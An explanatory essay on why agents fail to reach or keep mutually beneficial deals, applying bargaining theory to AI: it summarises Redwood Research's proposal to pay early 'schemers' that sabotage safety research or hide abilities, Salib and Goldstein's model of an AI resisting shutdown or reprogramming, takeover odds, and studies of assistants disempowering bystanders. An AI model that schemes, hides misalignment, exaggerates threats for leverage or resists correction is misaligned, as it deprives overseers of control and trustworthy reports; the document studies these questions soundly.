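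## What stops agents from making or keeping a deal that would help both?

Agents can fail to reach or keep a deal even when it would help all of them. Relatives who go to court over an inheritance, for example, usually know that the lawyers will take part of it and that they could all have had more by settling. Agents may find out who is going to win before they have agreed to share. They may disagree about how strong each of them is and have no way to check. Or one of them may expect to become strong enough to break whatever it promises now.

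### News that arrives before the deal

Suppose that either i or j will receive 100 units of a resource, with equal probability, and that both have square-root utility. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. If they agree beforehand to split the 100 equally, each gets a utility of √50, or about 7.07, for certain. But if they learn who the winner is before they have agreed, the winner has no reason to share. So if the winner will be announced before they can agree, each has an expected utility of only 5.

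The news doesn't change the total, and neither agent can use it to produce anything. It only prevents them from sharing a risk. Since 25 units for certain are also worth 5 to each agent, each would give up to 25 of its 50 units to delay the announcement until they had signed.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In a passage quoted by the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), he asks how much a whole community should pay for everyone to learn at once which of several possible futures will come about, and answers "NONE". That is right if the community can use the news only to trade. The post objects that the answer contradicts common sense, and it does if people can use the news in other ways, as a farmer can by sowing a different crop after hearing the weather forecast.

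Even unreliable news does some damage. Suppose a public forecast names the likely winner and is right with probability p. The favourite now expects a utility of 10p from refusing a deal, so it won't accept less than 100p² units, and the other agent won't accept less than 100(1 − p)².

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other accepts | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
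| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the forecast is right 80% of the time, Nash's rule gives the favourite about 82 units and the other agent 18. Before hearing the forecast, each agent was equally likely to be the favourite, so each expected a utility of about 6.65. They can still make a deal after hearing it, but the deal no longer protects them from the risk of an unfavourable forecast.

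Even a suspicion that one agent already knows the winner can prevent a deal. If j knows, it will sign only when it is going to lose, so j's willingness to sign is evidence that i will win. In this example, i should agree to an equal split if it thinks the chance that j knows is below about 59%. Above that, i does better to refuse, even if j in fact knows nothing.

### Should rivals agree before they know who will win?

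Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a possible intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in AI. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a lead that would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Each country therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

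As one side becomes more likely to win, the surplus from a deal shrinks. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept.

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Forethought also shows that the surplus should shrink on average over time, whatever the current odds. If both sides use all the available evidence, they can't predict which way the odds will move. Suppose the odds are 90% and are equally likely to move to 85% or 95%. The average surplus then falls from 6,016 to about 5,586. The stronger side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it part of the surplus they would lose by waiting.

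These gains come from the powers' dislike of risk. With linear utility, they would gain from an early deal only if the race itself was wasteful.

Rivals can also gain from a deal when they are uncertain about how much there will be, rather than who will get it. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if they have 100 each, and she agrees to give him 8 if they have 10 each. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. It is as good for Bob as having 35.5 units for certain, up from 31.6 without the deal. If they learn the amount before agreeing, whoever would have to give units away will refuse.

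The argument for delaying deals is that people may sign away things before they understand their value. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People might never recover from a mistake about future resources. Forethought therefore suggests testing whether people understand a deal, allowing ill-judged deals to be voided, and limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future claim. It still favours allowing some early deals, especially sharing agreements between great powers, though it considers these the hardest to achieve.

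Agents gain by agreeing before they know who will win, but they also gain by waiting until they know what they want and what the resources are worth. If they will learn all of this from the same events, they can't get both benefits.

### Why rivals misstate their strength

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight wars when they could divide what they are fighting over without destroying any of it. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises his three explanations. States may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to divide what they want, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

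To see how private information leads to a fight, suppose i and j dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A strong j would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight. A weak j would win with probability 0.3, so it expects 30 − 10 = 20. If both agents knew how strong j was, they could agree to a division that gives each what it expects from a fight plus half of the 20 they save by not fighting. A strong j would then get 80 and a weak j 30.

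But only j knows whether it is strong or weak, and i thinks the two are equally likely. If i offers 80, j will accept either way and i will keep 20. If i offers 30, a weak j will accept and leave i with 70, but a strong j will fight and leave i with an expected 20 − 10 = 10. The lower offer is worth 40 to i on average, so i prefers it to the higher one, and the two agents fight half the time. Agent i would offer 80 only if it thought j was more than about 83% likely to be strong.

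A strong j can't avoid the fight by announcing its strength, because a weak j would announce the same thing to get 80 instead of 30. The same goes for resolve, because an agent that doesn't mind the losses of war is in a better bargaining position, and any agent can claim not to mind them.

Proof of j's strength would help. If j can let inspectors count its weapons, a strong j will do so and get 80. If j offers no proof, i will conclude that j is weak, and a weak j will accept 30, so there is no fight. When there are many levels of strength, the strongest agents have the most reason to offer proof. The next strongest then have to offer it too, so that nobody mistakes them for weaker agents, and so on down to the weakest.

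Proof can also expose a weakness, since inspectors who count missiles learn where they are. Suppose an inspection would reduce a strong j's chance of winning from 80% to 60%. If the two agents equally divided what they save by not fighting, j would get 60, less than the 70 it expects from fighting without being inspected. j therefore refuses the inspection, and i can no longer infer that an agent that offers no proof is weak. In this example, j would agree to an inspection only if its chance of winning stayed above 70%.

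An inspector trusted by both sides would solve the problem by reporting the number of missiles but not their location. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could check whether each side is complying with an agreement without revealing compromising information. Computer programs might also disclose parts of their own code, though it may be very hard to prove what a complex program will do. A rival that pauses during a race to build such safeguards may also fall behind.

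As Redwood Research notes, the political scientist Robert Powell pointed out that private information can be seen as a commitment problem. If i could commit to not exploiting what the inspection revealed, j would have no reason to refuse the inspection.

Disputes over things that can't be divided are also often commitment problems. Two states that both want the whole of a holy city could draw lots instead of fighting, with odds that match their chances of winning a war. Fearon therefore thought that truly indivisible issues were rare. But the loser of the draw would still have its army, and the winner would have to believe that the loser wouldn't use it.

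### When one side expects to grow stronger

Agents who know everything about each other's strength can still fight if that strength is about to change. Suppose agents i and j have something worth 100 to divide in each of three periods, and can fight at the start of any period. A fight reduces each agent's payoff by 10, and the winner takes everything in that period and all later ones. Agent i would win a fight in the first period with probability 0.5, but a later fight with probability only 0.1.

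If i fights now, it expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If it keeps the peace, j can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, i could expect only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so j need not give it more than 10 over the last two periods. Peace therefore brings i at most 110 if j concedes only what it must. Even if i also got the full 20 saved by avoiding a later fight, it would have only 130, so it fights now.

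| | i gets | j gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight at once | 140 | 140 |
| Peace, with i taking all of the first period | 110 | 190 |
| Equal shares in every period | 150 | 150 |

A fight wastes 20, so both agents would prefer equal shares. They could agree to this if j's strength weren't going to change. In the second period, j would expect 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 from fighting and 100 from keeping the agreement, so i could trust j to keep it. But a stronger j would expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting. Because i knows this, it will fight rather than let j grow stronger in peace, which leaves j 10 worse off than if its strength stayed the same. If j could bind itself to equal shares whatever its future strength, each agent would gain 10.

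Smaller changes needn't lead to war. If i's later chance of winning were 0.25 or more, j could make up for i's loss by giving i a larger share in the first period. Making war more destructive deters i less than one might expect, because it also weakens i's position later. With the original probabilities, i would still prefer to fight now as long as each side lost less than 50 by fighting. If each lost just under 50, a war would waste nearly a third of everything they had to divide.

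### How to make a promise binding

One remedy is for j to deposit something it would lose by breaking the agreement. In the example, a deposit worth a little over 70 to j would be enough, because j would gain 70 by fighting in the second period instead of keeping its promise. But it is difficult to find someone to hold the deposit whom j couldn't overpower after growing stronger.

States have no government above them to do this, and Forethought considers what they could do instead:

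- They could grow in step, so that neither ever gains enough from a single violation to win outright. Each then has a reason to keep the agreement for the sake of later cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for a similar reason, to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation.
- They could agree for a limited time and then negotiate again. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side is stronger at the review will get better terms, so both may race to be stronger by then.
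- They could hand decisions to AI systems designed to punish violations, including violations by their own side.
- They could build a joint force to enforce the agreement, or merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union merged their trade policies.

Enforcing a deal depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. A state that can secretly build what it needs to win can avoid punishment until punishment no longer matters. Forethought is unsure whether great powers could enforce such a deal, but is more hopeful than not. AI systems that hold states to their promises might be harder to corrupt than a human police force, but leaders might find them too unfamiliar to trust.

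### Buying cooperation from an AI system

Redwood Research's proposal concerns schemers, its term for AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It focuses on early schemers, which have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable systems will soon replace them, and these may have different goals again. An early schemer is therefore in a poor bargaining position, but it can still offer humans something valuable.

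The developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security weaknesses. The foundation would let the AI spend part of the money once the developers had partly confirmed that it was cooperating. The rest would usually stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

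Even an AI whose utility is linear in resources might accept a deal. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of keeping control of the future, an early AI has a 1% chance of taking it, and later AIs have the other 29%. If the early AI's help would raise the humans' chance to 90%, they could offer it 2% of all resources in return, to be paid if they keep control. The early AI would then expect 1.8% of all resources instead of 1%, and the humans would expect 88.2% instead of 70%.

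But the AI has to believe that humans will keep their promise. If it were sure they would, it would accept anything above 1.1% of the resources. If it thought there was only a 25% chance that they would, it would want at least 4.4%. Humans can make up for some distrust by offering more, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick.

An AI has more reason to distrust an offer than most human negotiators do. Its developers can fake the messages it receives, train false beliefs into it and erase its memory of the talks. Developers may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, since a company can't bind its government or future generations. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, says developers are especially tempted to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment.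 The article describes proposed honesty policies, under which developers would mark genuine offers with a tag they never use in tests.

The AI also takes a risk by negotiating, because asking for terms suggests that it is misaligned. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* proposed letting the AI consider the offer in a demonstrably private workspace. Developers could also tell every system to negotiate as though it were misaligned, so that negotiating would not be evidence of misalignment.

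Humans also have reasons to distrust AIs. An AI that accepts terms in one conversation might not act on them in another. Humans can quickly check some of what they get from a deal, such as a demonstration that the AI has been hiding an ability, but they may need years to find out whether it did its best at safety research or gave up plans to take over. Quick exchanges therefore look more promising than long-term commitments, because neither side has to trust the other for long.

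The only experiment that Transformer describes gives limited support to the idea of paying models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, along with donations of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the experimenters made the donation. But the money had no more effect than letting the model take its objections to Fish. The experiment therefore suggests that an offer can change a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the payment causes the change.

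Such deals might also create bad incentives. Transformer points out that a reward for evidence of past scheming could lead an AI to scheme and keep the evidence to sell. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal worried that an early AI might exaggerate the danger from its successors to get better terms. This is another case of the private information problem, which humans could reduce by paying only for claims they can check.

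### Would legal rights make peace more likely?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the law instead of negotiating with one AI system at a time. Companies now own the AI systems they make. A company would want to shut down or reprogram a system whose goals only partly matched its own, because a better-matched replacement would be more valuable. The system would want to resist, because reprogramming would keep it from reaching its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

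They argue that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough. It would benefit the AI roughly as much as it hurt the humans, and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI became more capable. Threatening legal punishment wouldn't help much either, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could not enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the injured side might not survive to sue. But they could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing time for a medical discovery. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and a war would end all future ones, so both sides would have a reason to avoid war.

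Suppose a successful attack would bring either side a one-time gain of 100, and trade is worth 8 a year to each. Ignoring any preference for earlier gains, each side is tempted to attack if it expects trade to last 10 years, which is worth only 80, but keeping the peace is worth more if it expects trade to last 20 years, which is worth 160. The small contracts therefore help to keep a wider peace that no contract could secure directly.

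This works only as long as humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even if AI becomes better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can design 100 machines or inspect 100 in an hour, while a human can design 1 or inspect 10. The AI could design one more machine in the time it takes to inspect one, so it gains by giving a human anything less than one design per inspection. The human gives up only a tenth of a design for each inspection, and gains by receiving anything more than that.

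Comparative advantage shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but it doesn't show that the AI would gain more from trade than from taking the land and energy that humans use. Gaining more from trade than from taking was Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition for an agent to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, for which all-out conflict would be risky. They accept that a system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might have no need to trade.

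Trade could also make the AI stronger. If it used its earnings to improve its chances in a later war, humans, like i in the three-period example, would have a reason to attack before their own chances got worse. Legal rights would then help only if trade remained valuable enough to both sides as the AI grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that rights would be enough, and they propose that the law also impose duties on AI systems.

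### Making a failed deal less destructive

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither sees the other's commitment before making its own, their demands may add up to 120%. Each could promise to lower its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible, but that would give the other a reason to demand more.

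The Center's 2026 research agenda proposes safe Pareto improvements as a partial solution. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe one changes how the agents bargain, and does so in a way that has this property whatever strategies they started with. If p stands for the agents' original strategies and f for the change,

each agent's payoff under f(p) ≥ its payoff under p, for every p in the set considered

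Agents that disagree about what would be fair can keep their incompatible demands and agree only on what happens if bargaining fails, so that failure does less harm.

Suppose A demands 50% of the control over a future AI. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. A refuses, so B sets it off. They could keep their demands but add that, if talks fail, they will fight without doomsday devices. If the device would leave both with nothing and an ordinary fight is worth 30 to each, each gains 30. They could even accept the result of a simulated war, which would spare them the real one. The Center mentions single combat between champions as an imperfect historical precedent.

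A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. Suppose a gang demands money from a shopkeeper and threatens to burn down the shop. The shopkeeper appoints a negotiator who cares very slightly more about a worthless cardboard model of the shop than about the shop itself. The gang is as likely to get its money by threatening the model as by threatening the shop, and the model is easier to burn. If the negotiator refuses to pay, only the model burns. A person with such a preference would be hard to find, but designers might be able to give one to an AI.

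The gang would go back to threatening the shop if it thought the negotiator was less likely to pay to save the model. Safe Pareto improvements depend on several such conditions, some of which the Center treats as open problems.

The agents mustn't respond to less harmful failure by demanding more, as a driver might take more risks after buying insurance. The Center distinguishes two versions of this requirement. The first requires A to make the same demand whether or not B takes part in the scheme. The second requires A to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B wouldn't take part. Suppose A demands 60% whatever B does, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B would stay out. A meets the first requirement but not the second. B loses nothing by joining, but it faces a higher demand because A expected the scheme to make failure less harmful.

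To check either requirement, B has to know what A would have done in circumstances that didn't arise. If A is a program that B can inspect, B might be able to read this from the code, but people's intentions are harder to verify. The agents also have to choose the same improvement, which can become a new bargaining problem. The Center reports that in 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. These conditions include assumptions about how agents that stay out will behave, and in the proof the agents commit independently of one another.

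A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other commitments, and a well-meant rule could prevent an agent from adopting one. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve a change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage.

Even a perfectly enforced deal to avoid conflict may not attract agents that value conflict for its own sake. Two armies that want territory can accept the result of a simulated war, but an agent that wants its enemy to suffer gets nothing from a simulation in which nobody is hurt.

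## Does greater capability always mean more harm to others?

In the example with ten options, one agent gained from another's new capability if their values were positively correlated and lost if they were negatively correlated. The agent with the new capability was choosing for itself, but people also leave decisions to machines that must interact, such as self-driving cars on the same road. Whether people then benefit from more capable machines depends on how well each machine's goals match those of the person it serves and how well the machines work together.

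Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model this situation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Each person, or principal, leaves the choice entirely to their own agent. The agents play according to their own payoffs, but outcomes are judged by how well the principals do.

In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. If they choose the same route, they cause congestion. Each cell lists the first car's payoff, then the second car's.

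| First car's route | Second car's route | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The second car's preferences almost exactly match its passenger's, with a correlation ρ of 0.98 across the four outcomes. For the first car and its passenger, ρ is −0.16.

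Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so two fully competent cars both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car plans badly and takes the beachfront by mistake, the passengers get 4 and 6. Correcting this car's planning would therefore halve both passengers' payoffs. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, better planning would help both passengers, because a competent car would choose the beachfront instead of adding to the congestion on the autobahn.

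### Separating alignment from capability

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's utility function is to its principal's, once both are on the same scale. In the version used for the paper's experiments, it equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 1 for identical goals, 0 for opposite goals and about 0.29 for unrelated ones.
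- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply to what the others are doing. If its worst reply would bring it 2 and its best 6, an agent that gets 5 scores 0.75.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' goals are to the goal of maximising their total utility. It is 1 only if they all want the same thing.
- Collective capability is how far the agents can get from their worst equilibrium towards the highest total they could reach together. The cars' only equilibrium gives them a total of 6, and taking different routes gives them 8. Competent cars that can always reach at least 7 therefore score 0.5.

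The main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' shortfall, which is how far their total payoff falls below the best possible total. In words:

principals' shortfall ≤ misalignment + individual mistakes + failure to cooperate + mismatched weights

We need the last term because the agents may weigh one another's interests differently from how we would weigh the principals' interests. Even perfectly aligned and capable agents might then agree on a trade-off that gives one principal a little and takes a lot from another.

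Greater capability reduces the second and third terms but not the first. This doesn't contradict the example of the cars, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss. The first car's mistake can raise the limit on the passengers' loss while reducing their actual loss.

Agents with nearly the same goals can still do badly. The paper uses the traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in which an airline has lost two identical suitcases. Each owner names a sum, and the airline pays both the lower sum, adding a small bonus for whoever named it and deducting a small penalty from the other. Both owners want the sums to be high, but each gains by asking for slightly less than the other. The only equilibrium is for both to ask for the minimum. As the number of possible sums grows, the owners' collective alignment approaches 1, yet they lose almost everything they could have received. Better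 individual reasoning doesn't help, because it leads them to the minimum.

In experiments on random games with about ten outcomes each, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. Because the agents were mostly well aligned and the figures are averages, the results don't rule out cases like that of the cars. Capability was also harder to estimate than alignment from limited observations, because estimating it requires knowing what else an agent could have achieved, and agents that always play well may never reveal the worse outcomes.

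### Helping one person at another's expense

Delegation games cover only people who have an agent acting for them. An assistant that serves its user perfectly may still harm someone else, for example by booking every free meeting room for a manager so that the rest of the team has nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study this kind of harm to bystanders in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

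The paper measures the harm as a loss of empowerment. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions determine its future states:

empowerment of i in state s = I(i's next H actions ; the state H steps later)

Here I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone in a hall with four doors picks one at random. If each door leads to a different room, the choice determines which of four equally likely rooms the person enters, so empowerment is 2 bits. If two doors are locked and trying either leaves the person in the hall, empowerment is 1.5 bits. If all four are locked, it is 0.

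Empowerment is also 0 in a lift that goes to a random floor whichever button the passenger presses. The passenger may reach any floor, but has no influence over which. Unlike POWER, which averages over goals an agent might have, empowerment doesn't refer to goals. An assistant can therefore try to increase its user's empowerment without knowing what the user wants.

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings:

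disempowerment = (bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over a whole episode is lower than it would be with the reference assistant. Later steps count slightly less toward the total. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

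### When do the losses outweigh the gains?

An assistant does many things, some of which may help the bystander. The paper's theorem gives a condition under which the bystander loses overall. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference assistant. Let η be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes, added up over the episode. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander is then worse off overall if

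η × δ > ε

For example, suppose a trained assistant takes ten more trade-off actions than a random one, and each sets the bystander back by at least 0.2 bits. In the proof, these add up to a loss of at least 2 bits. If the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, the assistant disempowers the bystander.

This sum doesn't include the user's gain, which matters only because it explains why an assistant trained to help the user would choose such actions. A typical case is closing a narrow passage when that gives the user more influence and leaves the bystander with fewer places to go.

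The theorem does little more than subtract gains from losses, but each action's loss includes its later effects. If an assistant blocks a door for several steps, the same lost movement can count against more than one action. The condition is reliable only if ε is large enough to make up for this double counting. The theorem doesn't establish how often the condition holds, which the experiments are meant to show.

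### What happened in the grids

Disempower-Grid, the paper's set of simulated environments, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5×5 board with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell. Each earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which then moves to another cell. The assistant learns by trial and error over 1.25 million steps.

Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and learned to help the user reach it. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander. Yang and colleagues also varied the assistant's capabilities, using 100 randomly generated layouts for each level. The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in the following shares of layouts.

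| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but they are too large to be explained by chance in the last two, even though both kinds of assistant faced the same layouts. The choice of objective therefore mattered most when the assistant was most capable.

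Harm sometimes fell as capability rose. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box instead of only those beside them. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to need a way that hurts the bystander.

The ability to freeze the bystander affected the two kinds of assistant very differently. Those pursuing the user's goal often froze a bystander who moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think they treated the bystander's movements as interference. When estimating the user's empowerment, the other assistants already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

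In the layouts with the greatest harm, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

### How much the percentages depend on the benchmark

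The third assistant disempowered the bystander only by comparison with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander had no less power than if the assistant had done nothing. Whether failing to free someone counts as disempowering them depends on what we think the assistant owed them, and choosing a benchmark assumes an answer without arguing for it.

The benchmark may also affect the bottom row of the table. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. A trained assistant that rarely uses this ability can look good by comparison, which may partly explain the 27% figure.

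The paper's definition of disempowerment includes any loss, however small. If the rates follow this definition strictly, an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would leave the bystander below the benchmark in about half the layouts by chance. The rates between 43% and 61% are therefore hard to interpret on their own. The gap between 27% and 96% is better evidence because both rates come from the same layouts and benchmark.

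The layouts also aren't representative of ordinary shared spaces, because the program that generates them places boxes next to the user at the start, so the assistant usually has something to clear away. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to fetch a key before entering their goal, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

The published method of estimating empowerment is also simpler than the definition. It tries each possible first move, has everyone move at random for two more steps, and measures how much the first move reveals about the final position. Because the assistant also moves at random in these trials, the estimate reflects where the assistant has left the boxes and the bystander, but not how the assistant would respond to what the bystander did next.

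Finally, the user and the bystander never adapt to the assistant, much like the human in Harris and Suo's gridworlds. A real colleague who could never find a meeting room would complain or start booking rooms earlier. Yang and colleagues made this simplification to show that disempowerment can arise even in the simplest case. They leave open whether it would persist if bystanders responded.

### Which behaviour is harder to learn?

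Two older experiments help explain why capability has no fixed effect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two simple video games. Each agent used a neural network to learn which actions brought it the most reward, and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings.

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam. A player who is hit twice disappears for a time, leaving the other to collect apples undisturbed. Hitting someone earns no points. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

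In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf close enough receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf can hunt alone, but it does better if it first finds its partner or waits beside the prey until its partner arrives.

Larger neural networks had opposite effects in the two games, leading to more attacks in Gathering and less hunting alone in Wolfpack. A theory based only on payoffs would predict similar behaviour in both, since both can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

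Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how difficult each behaviour is to learn. A player can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but has to aim well to hit them. A wolf can catch the prey without attending to its partner, but hunting as a pair requires coordination. The larger network made the more complicated behaviour easier to learn in both games, and that behaviour was harmful in the apple game and helpful in the wolf game.

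This explanation also fits the assistants on the grid. Moving boxes at a distance gave them new ways to avoid harming the bystander, and freezing gave them a new way to harm it. If it is right, we can't predict a new capability's effect from its size alone. We also have to know which actions it makes possible or easier, and whether the agent's goal favours them.

Two other changes to the agents each affected cooperation the same way in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative. In Gathering, at least, this was because the benefit of attacking a rival comes only later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were more cooperative. In Gathering, the extra experience helped players dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and in Wolfpack it gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together. "Capability" therefore covers several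 things that can have opposite effects even within one game.

These agents didn't reason about each other's plans, and Leibo and colleagues apply their findings only to cooperation that arises from habit. Agents that deliberate might behave differently.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models can deliberate in words, and reasoning models are trained to do so at length before they answer. Researchers have tested both kinds in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

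A common example is the public goods game. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 16, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each.

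*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation in such games, while traditional language models did better. Models that cooperated tended to reason about the common good, and those that failed tended to work out what was best for themselves. The cooperative models punished and rewarded other players in ways that differ from human norms, so they weren't simply imitating people.

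*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. The paper compares this with an earlier finding that people who decide quickly are more likely to cooperate than people who take their time.

More capable language models don't always do more harm to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also cites GovSim, a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues in which models shared a resource that they could exhaust. The smaller models did worse, often because they took too much. This may be because a player who exhausts a shared resource soon suffers too, which gives a model that thinks ahead a reason to take less. It has no such reason to contribute in a single round of a public goods game, where contributing lowers its own payoff.

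Whether reasoning makes a model selfish may depend on how the model interprets its task. If it takes the task to be earning as many coins as possible, it is right not to contribute in a single round, and better reasoning will help it reach that conclusion. If it takes the task to be helping the group, the same reasoning might make it more generous. The result for repeated rounds is more worrying, because the reasoning models' groups ended up with less. But both papers date from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer models.

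### Penalising lost options

One way to protect others is to lower an agent's score when it takes options away. Yang and colleagues describe two main versions. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, measures which states remain accessible. Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner and colleagues, measures how well the agent itself could still achieve various other goals.

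With a penalty for lost access, an assistant might compare its options like this:

score = benefit to the user − weight × (states that are no longer accessible)

Suppose blocking a corridor is worth 10 to the user but makes five states inaccessible, while a detour is worth 8 and blocks nothing. With a weight of 0.5 per inaccessible state, blocking scores 7.5 and the assistant takes the detour, but with a weight of 0.3, blocking scores 8.5 and the assistant blocks the corridor. The method therefore needs both a suitable weight and a good way of counting what is lost.

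Research on side effects has mostly dealt with passive surroundings, such as broken or unreachable objects. Yang and colleagues point out that a bystander can lose influence even when every state remains accessible, like the passenger in the lift whose buttons have no effect. A penalty based on access would not count this loss. If the penalty also compared an action's results with those of doing nothing, it would give an assistant no reason to free someone who was already trapped.

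### Limiting power over others, or sharing the benefits

Another approach is to take away the abilities that give an agent power over other people. The grid experiments offer some indirect evidence on this. Among assistants that pursued the user's goal, those that couldn't freeze the bystander disempowered it in 58% of layouts, compared with 96% for those that could. But limiting an assistant's abilities in general didn't reliably help. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment did more harm when they could move only the boxes beside them than when they could move any box. Whether an ability acts directly on other people seems to matter more than how powerful it is. The comparison is rough, because each level of capability had its own set of layouts.

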